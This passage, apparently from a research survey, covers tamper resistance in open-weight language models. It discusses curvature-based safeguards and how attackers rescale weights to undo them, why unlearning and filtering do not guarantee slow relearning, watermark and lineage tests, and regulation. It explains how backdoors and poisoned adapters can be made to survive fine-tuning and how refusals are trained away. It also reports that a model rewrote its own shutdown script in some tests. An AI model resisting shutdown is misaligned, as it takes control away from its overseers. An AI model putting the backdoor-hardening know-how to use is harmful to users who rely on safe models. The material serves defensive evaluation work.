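Another theorem extends the result beyond SpecDef. If a model's inputs are bounded and its other components do not amplify signals too much, only the weight matrices can raise the curvature without limit. Any method that works by raising curvature arbitrarily far therefore relies on the same singular values, which an attacker can reduce in the same way. The team concludes that such methods may prevent accidents but cannot provide security against a determined attacker. The theorem does not cover methods that work in other ways.

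These theorems concern the speed of training for any purpose, so they also apply to watermarks and backdoors. A developer could use high curvature to protect a watermark from users who fine-tune the model, and an attacker could use it to protect a backdoor from a developer who tries to train it away. In both cases, someone who recognised the method could undo it with similar effort. High curvature would not protect a watermark from users who merge or quantize the model without training it.

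### Removing information does not guarantee slow learning

Even completely removing dangerous knowledge from a model does not guarantee that relearning it will take a long time, as several of the same researchers showed in October 2026. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* measures what remains by mutual information, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and is zero when the two are independent.

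The paper considers whether either of two versions of complete removal guarantees a minimum number of steps before an attacker can restore the removed skill. After perfect filtering, the weights are independent of the particular harmful examples that the developer left out. After perfect unlearning, the model's internal signals are independent of the correct answers to harmful questions.

A model with two factors shows why neither does. Let the input X be +1 or −1, let the correct answer be X itself, and let the model output

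a · b · X

with a = 0. The output is then always zero, whatever b is, and contains no information about the answer. Suppose that an attacker trains only a, with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step multiplies the remaining error by 1 − 0.1b².

| Value of b | Output at release | Error left after each step | Steps to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | never |
| 0.1 | 0 | 99.9% | 693 |
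| 1 | 0 | 90% | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 10% | 1 |

With b = 1 and a learning rate of 1, a single step restores the skill completely. A guarantee that depends only on the information left in the model must set the same minimum number of steps for all four rows, so that minimum cannot exceed the number of steps the fastest row needs. The paper proves this for any set of models with the same outputs but different weights.

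The researchers built a similar model to sort news articles into four subjects, on top of a language model with 160 million weights. They set one matrix to zero, so that the output contained no information about the subject, and varied the scale of the matrix feeding into the zeroed one. Retraining took a median of 1 step at full scale and 306 at one-fiftieth of that scale. At smaller scales, it did not succeed within 500 steps. An attacker can cancel this slowdown exactly by raising the learning rate, which at one-fiftieth scale means multiplying it by 2,500.

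In another experiment, the researchers scrubbed two of the four news subjects from a very small language model, and the model took 280 steps to relearn them. Rescaling its weights without changing its outputs cut this to 25 steps. Over three runs, the scrubbed model took 252 steps on average, while a model that had never trained on the news task took 75. Scrubbing apparently made the subjects harder to learn than if the model had never seen them, although the two models also differed in other ways.

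### The filtered models, tested again

The same idea explains how the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* could almost catch up with its unfiltered counterpart after rescaling. The researchers rescaled matrices that affect the output only through their product, then trained every weight on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology for 293 steps. These are the averages over three runs:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on 100 unseen questions |
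|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

On unseen questions, which test knowledge better than the training questions do, rescaling narrowed the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models by only about 60%, from 14.7 points to 6. With only 100 test questions, a 6-point gap is too small to show whether filtering still helped. Rescaling also made the unfiltered model learn more slowly than the filtered one, even though its developers had left nothing out of its training data.

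The experiment is too narrow to show that filtering adds little or no resistance in general. It used one pair of models, one set of questions, plain gradient descent and a single learning rate, whereas the original study trained on far more text. By the paper's own reasoning, a fair comparison would also rescale each model to learn as fast as possible, but the researchers rescaled the unfiltered model only to slow it down. The results do show that a difference in the number of steps alone is not evidence of missing knowledge.

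The general argument also applies to watermarks, backdoors and refusal. Rescaling the weights does not change a watermark's true positive rate, a backdoor's attack success rate or a model's refusal rate, but it can change how fast later training removes the property. None of these scores, measured at release, can therefore guarantee that the property will persist.

### What stands in the way of a single theorem

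Most proofs about survival and removal began as results about retention, while the two newest are mainly about exclusion. The table shows how far each proof extends.

| Result | Limit on the person changing the model | Retention | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christ and colleagues | Changes only the biases, without knowing the noise | Proved for a watermark | Does not apply |
| Zhang and colleagues | Can judge and edit the output | Rules out strong watermarks | Does not apply |
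| Bansal and colleagues | Moves the weights less than a fixed distance | Holds for any score | Holds for any score |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (majority vote) | Uses gradient descent on units that output 0 or 1 | Freezes every behaviour | Blocks all learning |
| Rosati and colleagues | Can afford a larger model | Limits protection by slow training | Limits protection by slow training |
| *Removing Information Content* | Uses gradient descent | Argument extends to release scores | Rules out guarantees from information alone |

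The limits in the second column are hard to combine because they use different units. Converting a distance between weights into a number of training steps requires knowing the gradients, and neither measures what an attacker knows. Distances and step counts also change when someone rescales the weights without affecting the output. Such rescaling can move even a classifier with a certified watermark far outside the guaranteed region, and the owner's test, which adds the same amount of noise to every weight, may then give a different result.

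A single theorem would also need a workable definition of a useful model. Christ and colleagues use distance as a substitute, Bansal and colleagues have to include models that no longer work, and the theorems about training speed do not involve usefulness. Zhang and colleagues define quality directly, but for individual replies rather than for models.

Retention and exclusion also require different kinds of bound. A proof of retention must show that no allowed change pushes a score below some level, while a proof of exclusion must show that no allowed training restores a skill in fewer than some number of steps. Standard results about gradient descent mostly give a number of steps that is enough for success, but an attacker may need far fewer. A proof of exclusion would also have to account for the attacker's data, which could include knowledge that was never in the model.

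Secrecy is the hardest assumption to apply to watermarks, backdoors and safety training alike. The proofs for the noise watermark and the signature backdoor depend on the person changing the model not having a key, but refusal and missing skills involve no key. A theorem covering all three properties therefore couldn't assume secrecy, and its guarantee for watermarks and backdoors would be weaker than what can be proved for them separately.

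## Consequences for tracing models and their outputs

People who trace AI models ask two questions. A newspaper editor may want to know which model, if any, wrote a letter to the paper, and has only the letter to examine. A developer may want to know whether a competitor's model descends from its own, and can query that model many times and sometimes has its weights.

An editor checking whether a model wrote a text needs a mark that influences almost everything the model writes, strongly enough to show in a few hundred tokens. A developer checking whether a model was derived from its own can use a much fainter mark, because it chooses the questions and can pool thousands of answers. Evidence that one model was derived from another therefore tends to last longer, as the weights are changed, than evidence that a model wrote a particular text.

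Fine-tuned copies of a model can inherit its watermark, so a detection points to the original model or any of its descendants. It doesn't identify the person responsible. Gloaguen and colleagues do not consider forged watermarks a fundamental problem for open-weight models, because anyone with the weights can make the model write harmful text that carries the genuine mark.

### Surviving one change and failing another

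A developer who tests a watermark only on compressed copies of a model will overestimate how well it persists, because compression is designed to preserve the model's outputs and fine-tuning on broad text is not. A distilled watermark can be almost fully detectable after the model is compressed to 4 bits, yet mostly gone after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web pages.

Tests of whether one model descends from another have different weaknesses. A simple test measures the cosine similarity between the two models' weights, which ordinary fine-tuning barely changes. But in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), this similarity fell almost to zero after pruning. Some pruning methods remove whole rows or layers, so the remaining weights no longer line up with those of the original. *AttnDiff* (2026) instead compares how the models distribute their attention over a text, and its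 similarity score stayed at 0.98 or higher for every pruned model it tested.

### Traits that nobody inserted

The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* calls such traits intrinsic fingerprints, as opposed to marks that an owner adds. A developer can use them even for models released years ago without any mark.

One such trait is the order of the units inside a layer. Random starting values decide which unit learns what, so two models trained separately on the same data arrange their units differently, but fine-tuning leaves each unit roughly where it was. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) match every unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measure the rank correlation between the two sets of positions. For a layer of 11,000 units, two unrelated models would show a correlation of 0.1 or higher by chance less than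 once in 10²⁴ comparisons.

The team tested 21 models with the same architecture and found all 69 related pairs. One of the models had started from Llama 2 and been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself was trained on. The same method linked Miqu, a 70-billion-weight model that leaked from Mistral in 2024, to Llama 2 70B. Their weights matched far too closely for chance, while Miqu and Llama 3.1 70B showed no such match.

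Anyone can defeat the basic test by shuffling the units, which leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore built another test that compares two weight matrices whose units have to be shuffled together. It still detected descent after they retrained individual layers from scratch, but only experiments, not a proof, support its false positive rate.

Models also retain traces of the order of their training data. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that models memorize recent examples slightly better than old ones. A developer who shuffled the training data can check whether a suspect model gives higher probabilities to the examples that came later. An unrelated model should show no such pattern.

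The correlation is usually tiny, between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. At a correlation of 0.01, it needs about 315,000 to reach a p-value of 10⁻⁸, which means an unrelated model would have a one in 100 million chance of showing a correlation at least as strong. The test reached that level for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. Three of the six that escaped detection had become much worse at predicting text.

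The same trace is much less useful to the editor, and for single texts it can't replace a durable watermark. One version of the test looks for phrases in the text that match particular stages of training. Its median p-value was 0.30 with 640,000 tokens from an unmodified model, and fell to 0.002 only with 6.4 million. Another version repeats the end of the model's training run on reshuffled data and compares how well each resulting copy predicts the text. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reached a median p-value of 0.0014 with only 640 tokens, though a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more. In experiments with very small models, this version lost its power after the models were fine-tuned on 1% as many documents as were used in pretraining.

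Inserted fingerprints can be as durable as intrinsic traits. The fingerprint in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) encodes an owner's identity in a pattern of answers, and nearly all of its bits survived fine-tuning on each of three instruction datasets. An inserted fingerprint can also identify an owner directly, but the owner has to insert it before anyone else obtains the model, and a hostile host may be able to block the check.

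### How often lineage tests are wrong

A similarity score means little until we know how similar unrelated models are. In July 2025, an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model derived from Alibaba's. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that people argued about the number for days until someone compared it with the correlations for unrelated pairs, which were roughly 0.3 to 0.7. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) includes this comparison in its method, counting matching answers as evidence only if they exceed the matches with unrelated control models.

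*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for shared mistakes, using 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently gives a wrong answer that an unrelated model usually does not. In one example, a descendant of Qwen2.5-7B gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions. An unrelated Qwen model did so for 10, the number expected from guessing among four options.

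| Test | What the tester needs | Related models found | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, basic test | Both models' weights | 69 of 69 pairs | Rate set in advance, with a proof |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of the training data, token probabilities | All but six of more than 40 | Rate set in advance, with a proof |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers to 40 questions | 87.8% of 98 pairs | 1% of 672 pairs |
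| Bin Adil and Aamir | Samples of both models' weights | 13 of 13 models | 0 of 107 comparisons |

The first two tests mainly cover further training. The 98 pairs in *Stemma* also include merged, quantized and distilled models, so its 87.8% detection rate is not for fine-tuning alone. Four earlier tests detected only 7% to 19% of the same pairs at the same false positive rate. They did worst when the original model was given plain text prompts but many of the suspect models were given chat-format prompts. When every model was given plain text, the best earlier test detected 82% and *Stemma* 90%.

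A false positive rate of 1% is too high for searching a large collection. Suppose a developer checks 10,000 models, of which 100 descend from its own. *Stemma* would find about 88 of the descendants and wrongly flag 99 other models. Its 1% rate is also uncertain because it is based on only about seven wrongly flagged pairs. *modelDNA* made no errors in 107 comparisons, but its true rate could still be almost 3%. The tests with a proof are better suited to searches because the developer can set a much stricter cut-off. With a cut-off of 10⁻⁸, a search of all 2.9 million repositories on Hugging Face would have about a 3% chance of producing a false match.

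No comparison of weights can detect distillation, because a student model trained on another model's answers has its own weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a student as independent. Similarity between weights also doesn't show which model came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to infer the order from the changes left by each round of fine-tuning, and *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) tries to tell a direct parent from a more distant ancestor.

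### Several ancestors at once

A merged model has no single parent, so asking which model it descends from can have several correct answers. Bin Adil and Aamir estimate each parent's share. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so a sample y of the merged weights should satisfy

y ≈ Σ αᵢxᵢ, with Σ αᵢ = 1

where xᵢ is the same sample from parent i and αᵢ is its share. The parents usually share a base model, which makes their weights almost identical. The method therefore subtracts the base, x₀, and fits the differences:

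y − x₀ ≈ Σ αᵢ(xᵢ − x₀)

For one published merge with shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, the tool estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. It did not classify the model as a merge, however, partly because two of the parents were very similar. The tool also needs a list of candidate parents. When the list omitted another model's true parent, the tool assigned a share of 0.44 to a grandparent, which reflects shared ancestry rather than how the model was made.

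If two models have watermarks with different keys, merging them evenly may leave about half of each watermark. That is too little to detect reliably in a text of 200 tokens, so the text would often trigger neither detector.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way. This duty began on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December, according to *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, the European Commission's official guide to a voluntary code of practice. The Commission accepts the code as a way to show compliance, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July. Providers who don't sign have to show that their own measures are adequate.

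The code requires a watermark on free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026). The Commission's guidelines exempt translations and source code, among other outputs.

European officials loosened the rules on open-weight models as they revised them. The first draft of the code suggested that developers of such models put marks into the weights during training, according to JD Supra's *EU AI Act*. Freshfields reports that the final version softened the requirements for model-level marking. The final guidelines, which Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content* summarises, apply the marking duty to open-source AI systems but not to components, including models, that are not complete systems. Developers who publish only weights, and people who fine-tune and republish them, may therefore have no duty to mark anything. The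 duty would begin with whoever turns the weights into a chatbot or another complete system. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could read the Act differently.

California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024 as SB 942 and amended in 2025 by AB 853, requires makers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to include hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Providers who license such a system to others must require them by contract to preserve its ability to add the disclosure. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled it, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Under the 2025 amendment, these duties start on 2 August 2026, and from 2027 sites that offer model weights for download may not knowingly host systems that do not add the disclosures.

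Lineage tests could help enforce the licensing rule, since they can show that an unmarked service runs on a descendant of the provider's model. Revoking a licence ends the right to use a model but does not delete downloaded copies.

### Who should mark a modified model?

There are good practical reasons to place the duty to watermark on the original developer. One watermark embedded before release can cover thousands of copies. It survives the most common kinds of compression, and merging the model's watermarked descendants largely preserves what remains of it. Many people who modify models are hobbyists who could not easily add a watermark themselves.

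A text watermark in the weights is not yet enough on its own to trace a model's outputs, because broad fine-tuning removes too much of it. Training the watermark to withstand merging gave little protection against fine-tuning. The developer also cannot test the watermark against modifications that nobody has made yet.

Whoever modifies a model can test the finished version. If they also run it as a service, they can use software to add a green-list watermark as the model generates each reply. That watermark doesn't depend on the weights, so earlier fine-tuning cannot have weakened it. The European rule suits this approach because it applies to the provider of the finished system.

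Marking every modified model again creates a problem for detection. If 1,000 providers each use their own key, a checker who tries them all at a 1% false positive rate for each key will get about ten false matches for every unwatermarked text. Keeping the overall rate at 1% means raising the z-score cut-off for each key from about 2.3 to 4.3. For a text of 200 tokens with a green share of 35%, the chance of detection then falls from about 80% to under 20%. The code requires providers to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. The options Freshfields lists include a shared detector and a public signal that shows which detector to use. A shared detector would help only if it used few keys or could narrow them down.

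On this evidence, the main duty should fall on whoever offers the modified model to the public, with the developer's watermark as a backup for copies that have changed little. This rule would not cover people who run a modified model privately and want untraceable text. A developer's watermark will help trace some of them, but only those who have not removed it by fine-tuning.

### What a claim of persistence should report

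The European code came into use before common tests for watermarks existed. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that providers will at first rely on their own testing methods. A provider could therefore call a watermark robust after testing it only against changes it survives.

A credible claim of persistence includes the type and size of the modification. For fine-tuning, this means the training method, the data, the number of tokens and steps, and the learning rate. For a merge, it means the other model, the merging method and each model's share. For compression, it means the number of bits or the fraction of weights removed. If the tester tried several settings, the claim should include the worst result among the settings that left the model useful.

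The claim also has to specify the kind and length of text used for detection. After instruction training, a distilled watermark can be easy to detect in news articles but almost undetectable in answers to instructions, so an average over both would be misleading.

A tester needs to measure the false positive rate separately, using ordinary text of the same kind. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the tester needs about 300 unmarked texts with no false alarms. For a lineage test, the tester needs unrelated models instead, including some with similar architectures and training data.

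Whether a fingerprint appears to survive also depends on the rule for declaring a match. For one fingerprint, *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) follows the original rule and counts a model as marked if at least one of eight secret queries gives the expected answer. If each query works only 10% of the time, independently of the others, the fingerprint still passes 57% of checks. Reporting only the 57% would hide how much of the fingerprint had been lost.

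A complete claim might be that, after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on 60 million tokens of web text at a stated learning rate, the detector caught 40% of 500 news articles of 200 tokens each, with a cut-off that flagged 1% of 5,000 human-written articles.

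## Consequences for safeguards in open-weight models

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which it hosts itself, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that OpenAI could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download more than 3 million times a month. Once the weights are public, a safeguard has to withstand any changes users make to them, and a mistake stays in every copy until its user corrects it.

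A developer can promise much more about safeguards when users weaken them by accident than when users set out to remove them. Rosati and colleagues call the first situation the safety regime and the second the security regime.

### Accidental erosion

A company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service usually wants to keep the model's refusals. Hossain and colleagues sort defences by whether they act before release, during fine-tuning or afterwards. The original developer controls only what happens before release, but such a company can also mix refusals into the new data, repair the model after fine-tuning and add a filter.

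The evidence supports the claim that developers can reduce how much safety training is lost when users change a model's weights. Refusals trained with varied wording lasted longer, merges between safety-trained models kept almost all of their refusals, and some defences worked well when an otherwise harmless dataset contained a few harmful examples. But otherwise identical runs of harmless fine-tuning sometimes differed by 26 percentage points in how often the model complied with harmful requests. A developer can therefore publish the range of refusal rates it measured after several common kinds of fine-tuning, but cannot promise that every user's version will fall within that range.

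Compressed copies are easier to vouch for if the developer makes them. The *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists two downloadable formats for Inkling, Thinking Machines Lab's open-weight model, including a 4-bit version. Rounding a model's weights to 4 bits can remove most of its refusals or almost none, so a developer should test the exact copy it publishes. Thinking Machines Lab advises users to run their own safety tests and to add content filters, rate limits and monitoring.

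### Deliberate removal

Someone who wants harmful answers will leave out the filters and ignore the advice. Current evidence doesn't justify promising that the model will still refuse after this person tries to remove its safeguards. Every model tested in TamperBench failed against at least one attack, and O'Brien and colleagues report that safeguards added after pretraining have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of harmful fine-tuning.

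In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward its own model, gpt-oss, for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it could still keep its scores on general benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or code had done little damage to refusals, but this training rewarded compliance directly.

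A developer can promise somewhat more about a skill the model lacks, because an attacker has to find suitable data and teach the model that skill. Even so, *Open Technical Problems* warns that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If an attack costs $50 and a safeguard makes it a hundred times as expensive, the $5,000 cost would deter some amateurs. But Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with at least $1 million to spend on computing, and $5,000 is at most 0.5% of that. An honest promise would therefore give a minimum cost for an attacker with stated resources.

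The developer also has to remove enough of the relevant data. OpenAI cut several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining data by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut. A model may need only half of the text on a subject to learn most of it.

Protecting one model achieves little if an equally capable one is available without safeguards. The nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model, on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for harm. The model refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face already offers thousands of versions of advanced models with their safeguards deliberately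 removed. A lasting safeguard therefore matters most in a model that is more capable than any unprotected one.

### Lasting safety and lasting backdoors

The results about gradients and curvature hold whether the property loss describes a refusal, a backdoor or a developer's mistake. A method that made good behaviour hard to remove could therefore also make backdoors and mistakes hard to remove.

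High curvature protects everything in the weights at release, so if an attacker had poisoned the pretraining data, the developer would protect the backdoor along with the refusals. Methods such as TAR protect one chosen property, and they don't necessarily protect a backdoor that the developer doesn't know about. But an attacker can use the same kind of method to protect a backdoor, as researchers have already done with image classifiers.

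If backdoors and refusal training were equally durable, the attacker would benefit more. A hidden backdoor is harder to test for than refusal, and it is still a serious threat at a success rate that makes refusal practically useless. Suppose that after later training each works 20% of the time, independently on every attempt. Someone who makes a harmful request twice will then get an answer 96% of the time.

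Mistakes can also involve safety. Li and colleagues count excessive refusal of harmless requests as a form of safety drift. A user who finds a model too cautious to answer medical questions would need to train some of that caution away. If the flattering version of GPT-4o had been an open-weight model that resisted all training, only people able to defeat the protection could have fixed it.

### Durable safeguards or correctable models

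The strongest case for durable safeguards is that a dangerous skill that appears in a closed model may soon appear in an open one. *Open Technical Problems* cites estimates that open-weight models are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. Without a safeguard that lasts, the developer of a model with such a skill has to release it unprotected or keep it closed. Wallace and colleagues think that even small open-weight models may eventually reach the level OpenAI treats as high risk. They expect safe releases will then need new approaches, such as methods that prevent harmful fine-tuning. Even an imperfect safeguard could stop people with little skill or money, and few honest users need a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

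The strongest reason to keep models correctable is that developers don't know at release which behaviours will turn out to be mistakes. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) argues that open weights let other people inspect and revise the choices of whoever trained the model. Fine-tuning also helps defenders. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to classify content according to a safety policy. General resistance to training would obstruct this work. A determined attacker could still undo protection based on high curvature by adding layers, but an ordinary user trying to fix a fault might not know how.

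On this evidence, developers should try to make a few dangerous skills hard to acquire and leave the model's general behaviour easy to change. Filtering the pretraining data suits this aim better than making the weights resist all training, because users can still train the model on other subjects. But the experiments with rescaled weights make it uncertain how much filtering slows an attacker, and *Open Technical Problems* leaves open whether filtering can limit skills such as hacking, which are closely tied to the skills defenders need.

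### What a developer inherits

A company that builds on someone else's model inherits everything in the weights, including changes made by people it doesn't know about. One group may have fine-tuned the model, another merged it with other models, and a third compressed it. An attacker may not need to alter the model itself. Li and colleagues describe attackers who publish a poisoned adapter, a small file of LoRA weight updates, and wait for others to add it to their models.

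A company that runs an open-weight model itself does not inherit the filters around the original developer's service. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that Concordia AI tested whether a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek would try to rewrite its own shutdown script. The model did so in 12% of tests with the provider's filters active and in 40% without them, so a company that judged it by its hosted version would have underestimated the problem.

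Fine-tuning a model on clean data is weak evidence that no hidden behavior remains. Strengthened backdoors in coding agents survived such fine-tuning, and in models that first had to learn the chat format, it even made a backdoor's behavior appear.

Testing a fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts adds little evidence about whether it still has a backdoor. Suppose a company believes there is a 1% chance that its model has a backdoor with a secret trigger. It fine-tunes the model on clean data, tries 10,000 ordinary prompts and sees nothing wrong. A backdoored model would almost always pass these tests, as a clean one would, so the tests alone should leave the estimate close to 1%. If fine-tuning removed half of all such backdoors, the estimate would fall to about 0.5%. But the company does not know what share its fine-tuning removes, especially for a backdoor designed to survive it.

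Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence built for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another. The attacks also varied in effectiveness. Some weight edits that had planted backdoors in older models had less effect on newer ones, and backdoors that had transferred from one language to another in earlier work did not transfer at all in models of 1 to 4 billion weights.

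Records of how a model was made could give better evidence. Developers can in principle use cryptographic methods to prove that they left certain data out of training, but according to *Open Technical Problems*, these methods require far too much computation for models with billions of weights and trillions of training examples. Until that changes, a company can choose suppliers whose models have a known history and limit what its own system can do, for example by denying a coding agent access to stored credentials so that no trigger can make it leak them.

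### Tampering in release decisions

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model would be if its safeguards failed. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the model to High capability in biology, chemistry or hacking. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI also considered whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

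Wallace and colleagues simulated an attacker with technical skill, suitable data and a seven-figure computing budget, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. After they removed gpt-oss's refusals and trained it further on biology, it scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, on three of the four main tests and one point above it on the fourth. Training on hacking produced no clear improvement, and the released model had not refused the hacking tasks even before this training. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High.

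The team did not give the competing open models the same training, so gpt-oss may have looked like a bigger advance than it was. But a real attacker might have achieved more with better tools, more data or further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. Wallace and colleagues also warn against judging each release only by what it adds to existing models. A series of small steps could still reach a dangerous level.

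Few developers reported similar tests that year. *Open Technical Problems* examined documentation for ten of the most downloaded language model families released between January and October 2025. Six developers described choosing training data with safety in mind, but only OpenAI reported tests of tampering, and none mentioned training models to resist it. Some developers may have done more than they published. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* recommends audits with full access to the weights and calls worst-case tests after harmful fine-tuning a crucial step before an open release.

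Before releasing Inkling in July 2026, Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned it to bring out its worst-case abilities and had four outside organisations test the model. The company concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. It also considered whether easy customisation would make harmful abilities easier to use. For more dangerous models, it proposes widening access in stages, such as monitored use and then fine-tuning on the provider's servers, before any release of the weights. It has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to each stage.

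DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December. It rates each model separately for hacking, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. ChinaTechNews describes three levels:

| Level | Capability in that area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedure |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of critical risks, measures to reduce them, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
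| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Analysis showing a margin of safety below critical thresholds, and committee approval |

Before it releases a model's weights, DeepSeek will test the model without external filters. ChinaTechNews mentions no fine-tuning in these tests. If there is none, the tests will cover only models with their refusals intact, although refusals are among the easiest safeguards for users to remove. The policy also relies on expert judgement where it could have set numerical limits.

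According to the counterterrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026), a US executive order of 2 June 2026 required federal agencies to adopt by 1 August a voluntary framework for reviewing models before release. Agencies must also develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyber attacks. Testing only the released version of an open-weight model could underestimate what it can do once its weights are changed.

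### What a persistence test should contain

A persistence test should first specify the attacker's money, computing power, data and skill, and whether the attacker knows how the safeguard works. Giving only a number of training steps is not enough, because the computing power a step requires depends on the model and the amount of text it processes.

Within that budget, the tester should search as an attacker would, trying several learning rates, optimisers and random seeds. Safeguards that held at a low learning rate gave way quickly at higher ones, and optimisers respond differently to curvature. If each run has an independent 10% chance of defeating the safeguard, a tester who tries once will see it hold 90% of the time, but an attacker who tries 30 times has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once.

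Tests should include changes other than fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems* points out that researchers have hardly tried pruning, merging or quantization as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models. As in tests of watermarks, testers should report the worst result from any change that leaves the model useful. They should also use more than one measure of harm. In TamperBench, increases in the main harmfulness score had correlations of only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other tests.

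Rescaling a model's weights can change how fast it learns without changing its outputs, so the tester should repeat the attacks on versions rescaled in this way, including some chosen to learn quickly. The tester should do the same with an unprotected comparison model.

If a safeguard appears to have removed a skill, the tester should measure how quickly the skill returns after brief training on related text and on unrelated text, and compare this with a model that never had the skill. This shows how much an attacker can recover. If fine-tuning has removed refusals, the tester should measure how many examples a cooperative user needs to restore them, which shows how easily an accidental loss of refusals can be repaired.

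The test should also check whether the safeguard makes other things harder to remove from the model. Before applying the safeguard, the developer can plant a harmless backdoor and a small factual error in a private copy of the model, then measure how much training it takes to remove each one with and without the safeguard. The safeguard would be worth having if it made a dangerous skill ten times slower to relearn but left the planted faults as easy to remove as before. If it slowed the removal of those faults just as much, it would also protect any real backdoor or error that the developer had missed.
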